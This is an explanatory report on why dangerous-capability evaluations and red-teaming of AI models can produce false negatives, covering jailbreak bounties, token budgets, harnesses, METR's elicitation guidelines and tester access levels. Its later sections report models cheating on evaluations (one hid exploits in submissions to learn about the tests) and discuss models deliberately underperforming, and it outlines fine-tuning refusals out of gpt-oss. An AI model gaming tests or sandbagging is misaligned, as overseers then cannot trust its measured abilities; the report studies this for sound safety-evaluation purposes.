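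The size of a prize roughly indicates how much effort a researcher can justify putting into winning it. Suppose a researcher values an hour of work at $200 and expects a 20% chance of winning. A $25,000 prize is then worth $5,000 on average, which justifies 25 hours of work, and a $50,000 prize justifies 50. If many capable people entered and nobody won, a reader could infer that finding a jailbreak would probably take a lot of work. The inference is weaker if only the first winner is paid, because each entrant has to allow for the chance that someone else will win first. The result is also weak evidence about criminals who expect to gain far more than $50,000.

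The size of a prize is only indirect evidence. It shows what OpenAI was willing to pay, but a reader would also need to know how many people tried and for how long. In its July announcement, OpenAI gave neither figure and did not say whether anyone had won. The GPT-5.5 terms placed all prompts, completions, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, so participants could not supply the missing information. The larger prize might mean that nobody had succeeded, or that OpenAI had fixed some jailbreaks and wanted people to look for more. The lack of a reported result from a bounty like this is not a negative finding, because nobody has reported that the attempts failed.

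### When a clean red-team report carries weight

A useful report states which adversary the testers were imitating. If they found no jailbreak while imitating a curious teenager with one evening, a team of specialists with a month and their own software might still find one. In its playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI recommends testing the strongest credible attack that the stated adversary could carry out within a defined budget. Too small a budget can hide a serious weakness. OpenAI adds that too large a budget can exaggerate one. That is a fair concern if the claim is about amateurs, but amateurs may later obtain a jailbreak that experts developed.

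The report should record the number of testers, their experience, the hours they worked and the approaches that failed. It need not describe those approaches in enough detail for someone to copy them. Testers also need a reason to keep going after the obvious ideas have failed, such as a bounty or a contract that pays extra for a verified bypass.

Recorded hours of unsuccessful testing are stronger evidence of a system's safety when the same people have broken similar systems before. UK AISI's record includes the GPT-5.5 result and an automated technique, announced in February 2026, that its blog says generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". If its team worked on a comparable system for several weeks and found nothing, strong defenses would be a more likely explanation than a lack of skill. If a team has no record of success, both explanations remain open. A record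 of success serves the same purpose as the positive control that Kaur proposed for capability tests, but only if the earlier systems resemble the new one.

Even a testing team's excellent record may not make its clean report convincing, because universal jailbreaks may be common. If a reader believes beforehand that 90% of comparable systems have one, and the team would find 90% of those, then after a clean report there is still a 47% chance that this system has one. A reader who has seen capable testers break one system after another should therefore want much more evidence than one clean report.

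Finally, testers must be free to publish successful attacks, or readers will see clean reports however weak the safeguards are. Penetration testing, the older field, has a standard procedure for whom to tell about a flaw and when, according to Nicholas Carlini, who started out as a penetration tester. Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop summarised on the blog Freedom to Tinker that his own procedure for AI flaws was little more than writing a paper and posting it online. Many speakers at the workshop also wanted legal protection for outside testers. Without it, a tester who finds a bypass may have a reason to keep quiet.

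### Testing in order to repair

One reply to these demands is that they rest on a misunderstanding of what red-teaming is for. CSO Magazine described the goal of penetration testing as finding vulnerabilities in live systems so they can be patched. On this view, a test that finds nothing leads to no repairs, and nobody should treat it as a certificate of safety.

Red-teaming is best at finding flaws, and every verified flaw is worth knowing about, even if the testers were few, hurried and badly paid. UK AISI's six hours of work on GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to change its safeguards, which was useful even if other jailbreaks remained. The British government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* also encourages this use, advising teams that build public services to test frequently during development, "not as a one-off check".

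But clients and developers do use the results as assurance. UK Government Security's *Penetration testing* defines the practice as a method for "gaining assurance in the security of an IT system", and companies have to pass such tests to enter the markets that Michel describes. OpenAI calls some of the prompts in its hacking campaigns "rule-out tests". Its safety advisory group also drew on an internal version of its report on the safeguards when finding that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks of GPT-5.5. People who rely on tests in this way need to know how hard the testers tried.

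Fixing a vulnerability also depends on negative findings. After a developer patches a bypass, someone has to attack the system again and fail before anyone can say that the patch works. UK AISI was unable to complete this check on GPT-5.5. Retesting with the original attack is easy, but establishing that a slightly altered version also fails takes more effort, and the developer still has to decide when to stop searching and release the model.

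For that decision, a measure of the skill and time an attack takes would often be more useful than a pass or a fail. According to NIST, a penetration test can determine the likely level of sophistication an attacker would need. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?* (2007) suggested timing testers of known skill. If they need 30 minutes to reach a target now and 20 hours six months later, the defences have probably improved. For an AI system, a developer could report how long each of several teams took to find a universal jailbreak before and after a repair, and how long the unsuccessful teams searched before giving up.

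## How configuration choices decide the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation

Capability testers assemble much of the system they test, so a failure depends on more of their own choices than it does in red-teaming.

| | Red-teaming of safeguards | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The product, with its filters and monitors switched on | The danger in question, and usually the underlying model |
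| What the tester chooses | The attack | The model version, refusals on or off, fine-tuning, harness, tools, budget, number of attempts, scoring and pass mark |
| What success looks like | The system gives harmful help that the safeguards should have stopped | The model completes tasks that stand for the danger |
| What a failure depends on | The strength of the safeguards, and the testers' skill, time and motivation | The model's ability, and how well the testers set it up to show that ability |

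Two honest teams can therefore test the same model without error and reach opposite conclusions. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written after joint work with the security company Irregular in March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. UK AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles, or about 5.4 percentage points in this example. Suppose both teams count the capability as present once the success rate reaches 20%. A team that allows 10 million tokens would measure about 17.5% and report a negative finding, while a team that allows 20 million would measure about 23% and report a dangerous capability.

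### Which model the testers run

A developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and testers have to run one of them. If they test an early checkpoint, they may correctly report that it lacks an ability that the released version has. In the tests described earlier, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower" after an older one had failed. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that estimates of the best models' abilities can change without a new model release.

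Testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's refusals in place, because a test that counts only correct answers scores a refusal as a failure. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The released version scored about 0% on free-response questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score was not a measure of its ability. After OpenAI's researchers trained the refusals away and gave the model extra training in biology and web browsing, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

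UK AISI avoids part of this problem by switching off developers' filters on hacking requests when measuring underlying capability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen kind of task, can add ability as well as remove refusals. Attackers can fine-tune any model whose weights they have downloaded or stolen, so a test without fine-tuning may measure a weaker system than the one they would use. Outside testers can fine-tune a model only if the developer gives them the access to do so.

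### Harness and tools

On long tasks, a model has to keep track of what it has already tried, and how well it does this depends largely on its harness. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier work so that the model keeps the relevant information as the record grows. OpenAI concludes that testing some models without compaction would underestimate their ability.

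Anthropic and METR got very different scores for the same model on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. On a subset of the tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7, but METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers was about ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain the whole difference between the testers.

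UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would. These techniques include writing better prompts, giving the model tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other.

Access to tools affects results more in some fields than in others. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser. Browsing accounted for much of the improvement on biology tests. On hacking tasks, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. UK AISI gives models internet access in some hacking tests because a capable human attacker would have it. A test without internet access could miss an attack that depends on looking something up.

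The right harness depends on what the testers want to claim. In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI distinguishes claims about what one system can do from comparisons between systems. For a claim about one system, testers should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. For a comparison, they should keep tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. Testers can easily produce a false negative by running a comparison and then treating a low score as evidence that a capability is absent.

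UK AISI deliberately runs one of its tests in a weak configuration so that it can track models' progress over several years. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per hacking task and uses a simple harness, which AISI says understates what they can do. Under the token limit, GPT-5.5 failed at least one attempt at one of the six longest tasks, but it solved that task on every attempt without the limit.

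### Budget

An evaluation can miss a dangerous capability if its token budget is too small. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model the institute tested completed "The Last Ones", its simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A team with a limit of 10 million would have reported that every model failed, including Mythos Preview. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on UK AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks) by up to 59%, and that performance was still improving at the highest budget.

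A small token budget cuts off long, difficult tasks first, and these are usually the ones that matter most for safety. UK AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a hacking or software task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. AISI estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, it estimates they would reach the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

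A score that is still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on what the model can do. Let S(T) be the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time each has used T tokens. A solved task stays solved, so S can only stay level or rise as T increases. If the testers stop at 50 million tokens, they learn S at that point and nothing directly about S at 100 million. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure how fast the score is still rising at the limit by comparing it with the score at half the budget:

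**g = [S(T) − S(T/2)] / log₁₀ 2**

If a model has solved 37% of tasks by 25 million tokens and 40% by 50 million, g is 3/0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, treat a g below 1 as a plateau. By that standard, all ten models they examined on UK AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

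A larger budget helps much more on some kinds of task than on others. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five public benchmarks, with budgets well above usual.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
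| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. None of the five benchmarks directly measures a dangerous capability, but the results show why testers cannot assume that a budget large enough for one kind of task will be enough for another.

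A score that levels off as the budget grows is better evidence of a capability limit than one that is still rising, but a plateau can also result from the setup. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and kept the best, the share of conversations with an above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. Nearly all the models' attempts on this benchmark ended when they began repeating themselves, so they may have been settling on an answer too early.

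Larger token budgets can be affordable. In the March 2026 tests, UK AISI paid about $10 on average, and always less than $60, for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. The total cost grows with the number of tasks and repeats. At $10 per attempt, the 299 failed attempts needed to rule out a 1% success rate on one task would cost about $3,000.

Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is very high at small token budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. It also helps readers judge how serious a low success rate is. A model that succeeds 2% of the time at $10 per attempt costs an attacker about $500 per success, which many criminals could afford.

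### Attempts and scoring

Developers sometimes give a model one attempt at a task that a real user could try repeatedly. Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. The higher figure is more relevant if users can recognise the best of several results, as they often can with code.

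The best way to divide a budget among attempts also depends on the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts solved 61% of questions, while one long attempt with the same total budget solved 42%. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Testers who keep dividing the budget in the way that suited older models may therefore underestimate what newer models can do.

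Evaluators also choose whether to tell the model when an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model resubmit answers raised the share of questions it solved by 25 percentage points when it learned whether each answer was correct, but by 9 points when it did not. Hackers can usually tell when an attack has worked, so a hacking test without feedback is likely to understate the danger. Novices in a laboratory often cannot tell whether they have succeeded, so a biology test with feedback may overstate it.

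Scoring rules can also turn a success into a failure. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, in some cases because the model had found a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. If the danger is that a model finds a working exploit at any point, counting only its last submission will miss some of the times it found one.

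### The pass mark

We can infer little about safety from a score until someone decides how high a dangerous score would be. If that threshold is too high, even a perfectly run test can produce a false negative. In their 2025 reports, the leading developers often published results and concluded that the model was not dangerous, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

OpenAI wrote in its o3 report that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On three of the four biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its threshold, without explaining what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Google DeepMind based a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro partly on six multiple-choice tests, and gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned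 thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on.

Developers may consider more than scores when they judge risk. Wallace and colleagues describe OpenAI's decisions about risk as "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. That is reasonable, but it makes a written explanation more necessary, because readers cannot work out the conclusion from the scores. The missing explanation does not show that the models were dangerous. DeepMind's hacking scores, for example, were low enough to suggest that its conclusion about hacking was right.

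OpenAI has since stopped relying on negative findings in the two most disputed areas. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biology and hacking, which means OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for them. It places them below High only in AI self-improvement. A developer that assumes a dangerous capability is present doesn't need to justify a pass mark, but it does have to show that its safeguards work.

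In its guidance for outside testers, OpenAI also asks for the budget, harness and elicitation methods. These details would answer many complaints about elicitation, but OpenAI does not ask for the score that would have led to the opposite conclusion. Testers could easily add that score, and readers would learn more if testers set it before running the test.

### METR's procedure for elicitation

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for deciding whether a failure reflects the model or the testers' setup. The guidelines are meant to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation work, without doing all of that work.

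Testers divide their tasks into a development set and a test set. They improve the model's training, prompts and tools on the development tasks, and keep the test tasks for the final measurement. If they tuned the system on the test tasks, they might teach it how to pass those particular tasks and little else. At each round, they read the records of failed attempts and sort the failures into three kinds:

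- *Spurious failures* have little to do with underlying ability and are easy to fix for nearly all tasks. Examples are ethical refusals, software bugs, and giving up with most of the budget left.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
- *Trade-offs* are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere.

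The testers must fix every spurious failure. They must also make a good-faith attempt to fix the real failures, until they have dealt with all the major types, or have dealt with the five most important and are finding only new types. They then run the test set. They must still fix any spurious failures there or count them as successes, but real failures count as failures.

Suppose a test task requires a model to find a password on one simulated machine and use it to read a file on another. The pass mark is 50%, and the model makes ten attempts.

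| What happened | Attempts | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model read the file | 1 | None |
| It stopped and waited for a human to approve the next step | 3 | Spurious |
| The harness cut off the end of the instructions | 2 | Spurious |
| It checked each step until it ran out of tokens | 2 | Trade-off |
| It misunderstood how the second machine checks passwords | 2 | Real |

The raw score is 10%, which looks like a clear negative finding. Under METR's rules, the testers may count the five spurious failures as successes, which raises the score to 60%. If they also choose to treat the trade-offs as spurious, the score rises to 80%. Alternatively, they can fix the two spurious problems and repeat the five affected attempts. If two of the five then succeed, the score is 30%, which is still a negative finding but a much more credible one.

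Sorting failures into real and spurious leaves room for judgement, and a tester who wants a low score could call too many of them real. METR therefore asks for a written explanation of every failed attempt, which a third party can check against the transcript. A spurious habit, such as repeatedly waiting for approval, should recur in the same direction and be something an attentive person without expertise could spot. If repeating or excluding attempts lowers the total score significantly, METR also treats that as evidence of manipulation.

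Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover later improvements. They do not have to promise that nobody could ever find one. METR suggests checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to beat the score.

METR called the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that failures fall into these three groups. Its later practice gives more weight to comparability. OpenAI describes METR's time-horizon tests as a fixed setup, with shared tasks and a small set of reusable harnesses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its own Codex harness. METR also publishes ranges, such as 75 to 350 minutes for the time horizon of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

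UK AISI now tests the best models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the number of tokens beyond which a model solves no new tasks, and to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. If the forecasts work, testers who can't afford 100 million tokens per attempt could estimate the results they would get with that budget.

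### Fine-tuning a model to find the worst case

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, by Wallace and colleagues, is one of the most thorough published attempts to make a model as dangerous as possible before release. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it or control how people modify it, so the researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

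Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% and preserved its general abilities. To make it more capable in biology, they trained it to use a browser and gave it specialised data, including laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors for the model to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

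The biology training helped considerably, but the modified model still scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it was a point ahead. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. The hacking training made little difference. On simulated networks, the model scored 0% without hints, as did every other model tested. The researchers also tried imitating successful solutions and selecting among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

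OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded from this work that the model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. OpenAI then released the model.

The study is much stronger evidence than a test of the released model, especially in biology, where the researchers removed the refusals and added both knowledge and tools. The hacking result is less convincing. Wallace and colleagues attribute many failures to poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon. Under METR's guidelines, some of these would count as spurious and the testers would have to fix them. The researchers also acknowledge that their harness was simple and that more elaborate ones have improved performance in other work.

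OpenAI also judged the modified model to be below High in biology largely because it did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The o3 report did not explain that judgement well, so a reader who doubts it has reason to doubt the conclusion about gpt-oss too. OpenAI's other conclusion, that gpt-oss added little to the dangers of existing open-weight models, does not depend on o3. The researchers compared gpt-oss with rivals that they had not fine-tuned, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous. Even so, on most biology tests at least one rival scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss.

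### When cheating makes a model look more capable

Configuration can also make an evaluation overstate a model's capability. A model that finds the answer in a hidden file, for example, gets credit for a skill it may not have. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it. According to The Decoder, the institute's figures range from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

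METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers removed successes that came from exploiting the tests, according to OpenAI. An inflated score usually leads to a false alarm, but it can also contribute to a false negative about a later model. If METR had left the estimate at 13 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked slightly weaker than its predecessor, with a time horizon of 11.3 hours when cheating is counted as failure. Compared with the corrected 6 hours, its time horizon is almost twice as long.

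METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. Besides the two estimates mentioned earlier, it calculated a third that left out the attempts with cheating.

| How METR treated attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
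| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Leaving out those attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but here it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The cheating may also be evidence of a dangerous skill. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass, which is fairly good evidence of hacking ability, though poor evidence of software engineering ability.

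METR thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Testers can therefore reduce the problem by stating clearly what is forbidden, fixing the flaws that models exploit and rerunning the affected attempts. Reports should also give the result under each scoring rule, as METR did here, because a single figure would have hidden a more than twentyfold difference between the results.

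### When elicitation puts a limit on risk

Even when testers elicit a model's capabilities well, the score supports a negative finding only if they did so at least as well as anyone who might later use the model to cause harm. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes cases where people draw out the dangerous behaviour from cases where the model behaves more dangerously in use than it did under test.

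When the danger comes from people, testers stand in for the attackers, and readers can compare the two groups' skills, numbers and resources. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists acting alone. If the contractors are more skilled and more numerous than the terrorists, their failure is good evidence that the terrorists would fail too. The same contractors would be a poor substitute for a government's hacking unit.

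The comparison holds only while conditions stay the same, because attackers can use harnesses and training methods developed after the test. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, testers can repeat the evaluation as methods improve, and the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the results get worse. With open weights, the developer can repeat the test but can't withdraw the model. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team to represent the whole machine-learning research community. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is therefore better evidence of the limits of what attackers could do with the methods of 2025 than of what they could do later.

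If evaluators worry that the model itself underperforms, its failures under ordinary prompting are weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Fine-tuning it on the dangerous task can give stronger evidence, but Redwood Research argues that this works only if the training tasks are similar enough to the test tasks that a model which underperforms on the test would also underperform in training. The training must then penalise the underperformance and succeed in removing it.

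These conditions can fail without any deception by the model. Testers may have only a few expert demonstrations to train the model on, and the demonstrations may also teach it to work like a human when another approach would work better. On RE-Bench, for instance, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training the agents to imitate the humans could make them worse at the task, and testers would then mistake the effect of the training for a limit of the model.

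## The access, time and know-how that outside testers are given

The developer limits outside testers' chance of finding a danger by deciding which versions of the model they can run, what they learn about it and when they have to stop. Even a team that carefully follows METR's elicitation procedure can miss an ability if the developer does not let the testers fine-tune the model or gives them only a few days.

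When METR tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023, the team could not fine-tune the model to remove mistakes that looked easy to fix. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described the work in a 2024 podcast interview, Filan's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. The testers compensated by helping the model themselves. GPT-4 was bad at using websites, for example, so a person acted as its browser, describing each page and clicking or typing as the model asked. When the model referred to text that did not exist, the testers corrected it.

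The team wanted to know whether anything besides these mistakes held the model back, and found that when testers helped it past one obstacle, it tended to fail at another. Failures despite help are more informative than failures without it, and Barnes agreed with Filan that the failures despite help gave a soft upper bound on what GPT-4 could do.

That bound still depended on assumptions the team could not check: that its prompts were in a format GPT-4 knew from training, that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model sensibly, and that nobody had overlooked a very easy improvement. These assumptions seem to have held. The team had forecast how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things the team thought it couldn't, and Barnes says the number of surprises was at the low end of the forecast. But GPT-4 was so far from managing the dangerous tasks that the conclusion would have held even if the team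 had been somewhat wrong, whereas errors of that size could change the conclusion for a model near a threshold.

Barnes also described an experiment that would reassure her more. Testers would collect the key decisions in a long task, such as whether a strategy is promising or whether to start again, and train the model to make them correctly, which requires fine-tuning access. If the model still could not learn to make them, the testers would have fairly good evidence of a real limit.

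### Access to the model, to information and for long enough

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can give or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs. The developer may also let them read the model's written reasoning, switch off its filters and use a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access also lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. White-box access lets them view and change the model's internal computations.

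Information about a model covers its training data, deployment and safeguards, as well as the developer's own test results. For example, the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation) might tell a model to avoid certain chemistry questions. Testers who have not seen these instructions may wrongly conclude that the model is unable to answer those questions.

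Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, AL1 to AL3. The table summarizes these levels and, for comparison, adds testers who have to wait for the public release.

| | Access to the model | Information | Time | A false negative that the next level could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early access | The released product | What the developer publishes | None before release | The model refuses, and testers score the refusal as inability |
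| AL1 | Black-box, with a helpful-only version and filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | The model has the knowledge, but no prompt brings it out and fine-tuning would |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also the developer's evaluation methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | The model hides an ability in its answers, but its internal activity gives it away |
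| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal reports, transcripts and the design of the harness | More than 20 business days | There is no higher level |

Moving from AL1 to AL2 access also helps testers find rare behaviour. Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare harmful outputs needs the model's output probabilities, which testers with AL1 access cannot see. There is less evidence about the step to AL3. White-box methods have uncovered hidden behaviour in open models, but Charnock and colleagues report that no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model as of January 2026.

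More information can expose mistakes that the developer and the outside testers share. OpenAI once told METR that its own internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such a statement, which is the kind of information AL1 provides, gives some reassurance. But if both teams had used the same faulty harness, their results would have agreed and both would have been wrong. A description of OpenAI's methods, which AL2 provides, could have revealed the shared harness, and transcripts of the internal tests, which AL3 provides, could have shown it failing.

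Generous access in one dimension only partly makes up for poor access in another. Output probabilities let testers reach a precise estimate with fewer runs, which helps if time is short, but thousands of pages of internal transcripts do not help a team that has no time to read them. A report with a negative finding should therefore state what the testers received in each dimension. A report that gives only "AL2" could leave out that the testers had fine-tuning access for just three days.

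Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading developers. Developers have at various times let outsiders fine-tune models, adjust how they generate text and see output probabilities, so most of the model access that AL2 requires has a precedent.

### Days instead of weeks

Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers with a few weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and simple prompting. They don't have time to design new tests, build a harness that suits the model or rerun a test that went wrong. If they find a broken task on the last day, they have to discard it or report a failure that the task may have caused.

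The formula for hours of red-teaming can also give a rough estimate of how much a deadline limits elicitation. Suppose a team needs ten working days on average to find a setup that elicits a certain ability, with the same chance of success each day. It would miss the ability 61% of the time in five days and 14% of the time in twenty. A larger team could do some of the work faster, but testers often have to see how one run failed before they can improve the next.

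Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The code also calls for "appropriate" model access, information and time. It treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations but otherwise leaves the term largely undefined.

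The code names three standards for developers: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and they read AL1 as the minimum. They argue this partly on the grounds that the code already requires signatories to give outsiders who monitor a released model the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning, and that giving outsiders the same access before release would burden developers about as much and create similar security risks.

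This reading is plausible but unofficial, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that others may interpret the code differently. The standard itself also has a weakness, because the code defines best practice as what model providers generally accept. This gives the companies under evaluation some collective influence over how much access they must give.

Even so, the code is a considerable change from the situation Barnes described in 2024, when METR had no right of access to any model. When a company gave it access, METR usually signed a non-disclosure agreement and had to ask permission before publishing anything. Barnes said nobody should regard METR as overseeing companies until someone required those companies to give evaluators adequate access and let them publish.

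Outsiders can also test a released product without an agreement with the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that legal safe harbours for such evaluators can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. These testers have no deadline, but they work with the safeguards on, and public rate limits may prevent them from making enough attempts. Their findings also come too late to affect the release.

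### Who should do the elicitation

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about how to get good results from its model, because it knows which prompt formats and tools it trained the model to use, and its staff may have worked with the model for months. But a high score means more safeguards and perhaps a delayed release, so the developer has a reason to stop improving the test setup while the score is still comfortably low. Outside testers have less reason to stop early, but they may spend much of their time learning what the developer already knows.

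METR's higher RE-Bench score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 suggests that outside testers are not always weaker than a developer's own team. But they can lack expertise in the subject of the test. Barnes says that METR has difficulty working on hacking tasks that nobody on its team understands, and that few people are qualified to check the hardest machine learning tasks.

To combine skill with independence, the developer could do the elicitation while outsiders review every failed run, using the written explanations that METR's guidelines require. If the developer blames the model's reasoning but the transcript shows that a tool crashed, the reviewer can ask for another run. In Barnes's view, someone outside the companies must, at minimum, be able to look at an evaluation and judge whether it shows that a model is safe. METR did related work on gpt-oss, recommending changes to OpenAI's worst-case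 experiments and later publishing an account of OpenAI's response.

If there are too many transcripts to read, reviewers can read a random sample. Suppose 10% of a large set of failures are spurious. A reviewer who reads 20 transcripts has a 12% chance of seeing no spurious failures (0.9²⁰), and a reviewer who reads 29 has a 5% chance. The reviewer has to draw the sample, because a developer that picked the transcripts could leave out the embarrassing ones.

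Under this arrangement the developer chooses the tasks, the tools and the budget. It also keeps the records, so reviewers have to trust that they have received every run. A transcript shows what went wrong in one attempt, but not what else the developer could have tried. If the developer never used a harness that would have tripled the score, every failure may look like evidence that the model can't do the task.

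Alternatively, outsiders can run the tests themselves with help from the developer, such as the guide to the Codex harness that OpenAI gave METR. With this help, testers can start from a competent setup and spend their time improving it. Because they run the tests, they also see every run and decide when to stop.

However, the developer decides what goes into the guide. A harness built for everyday programming may work badly for attacking a network, and testers who follow the developer's advice may repeat the developer's mistakes. Testers can partly check their setup by first running an ordinary benchmark on which the developer has published a score. If they score much lower, their setup is probably poor, and a negative finding from it would mean little. Matching the score shows only that they can use the model about as well as the developer did on that benchmark.

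In both arrangements, the developer may know a better technique and not mention it. Testers are more likely to hear about it if they work alongside the developer's staff.

### Testers who work inside the company

In an embedded assessment, a developer gives outside evaluators much the same access to its internal systems, staff and documents as an employee has. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

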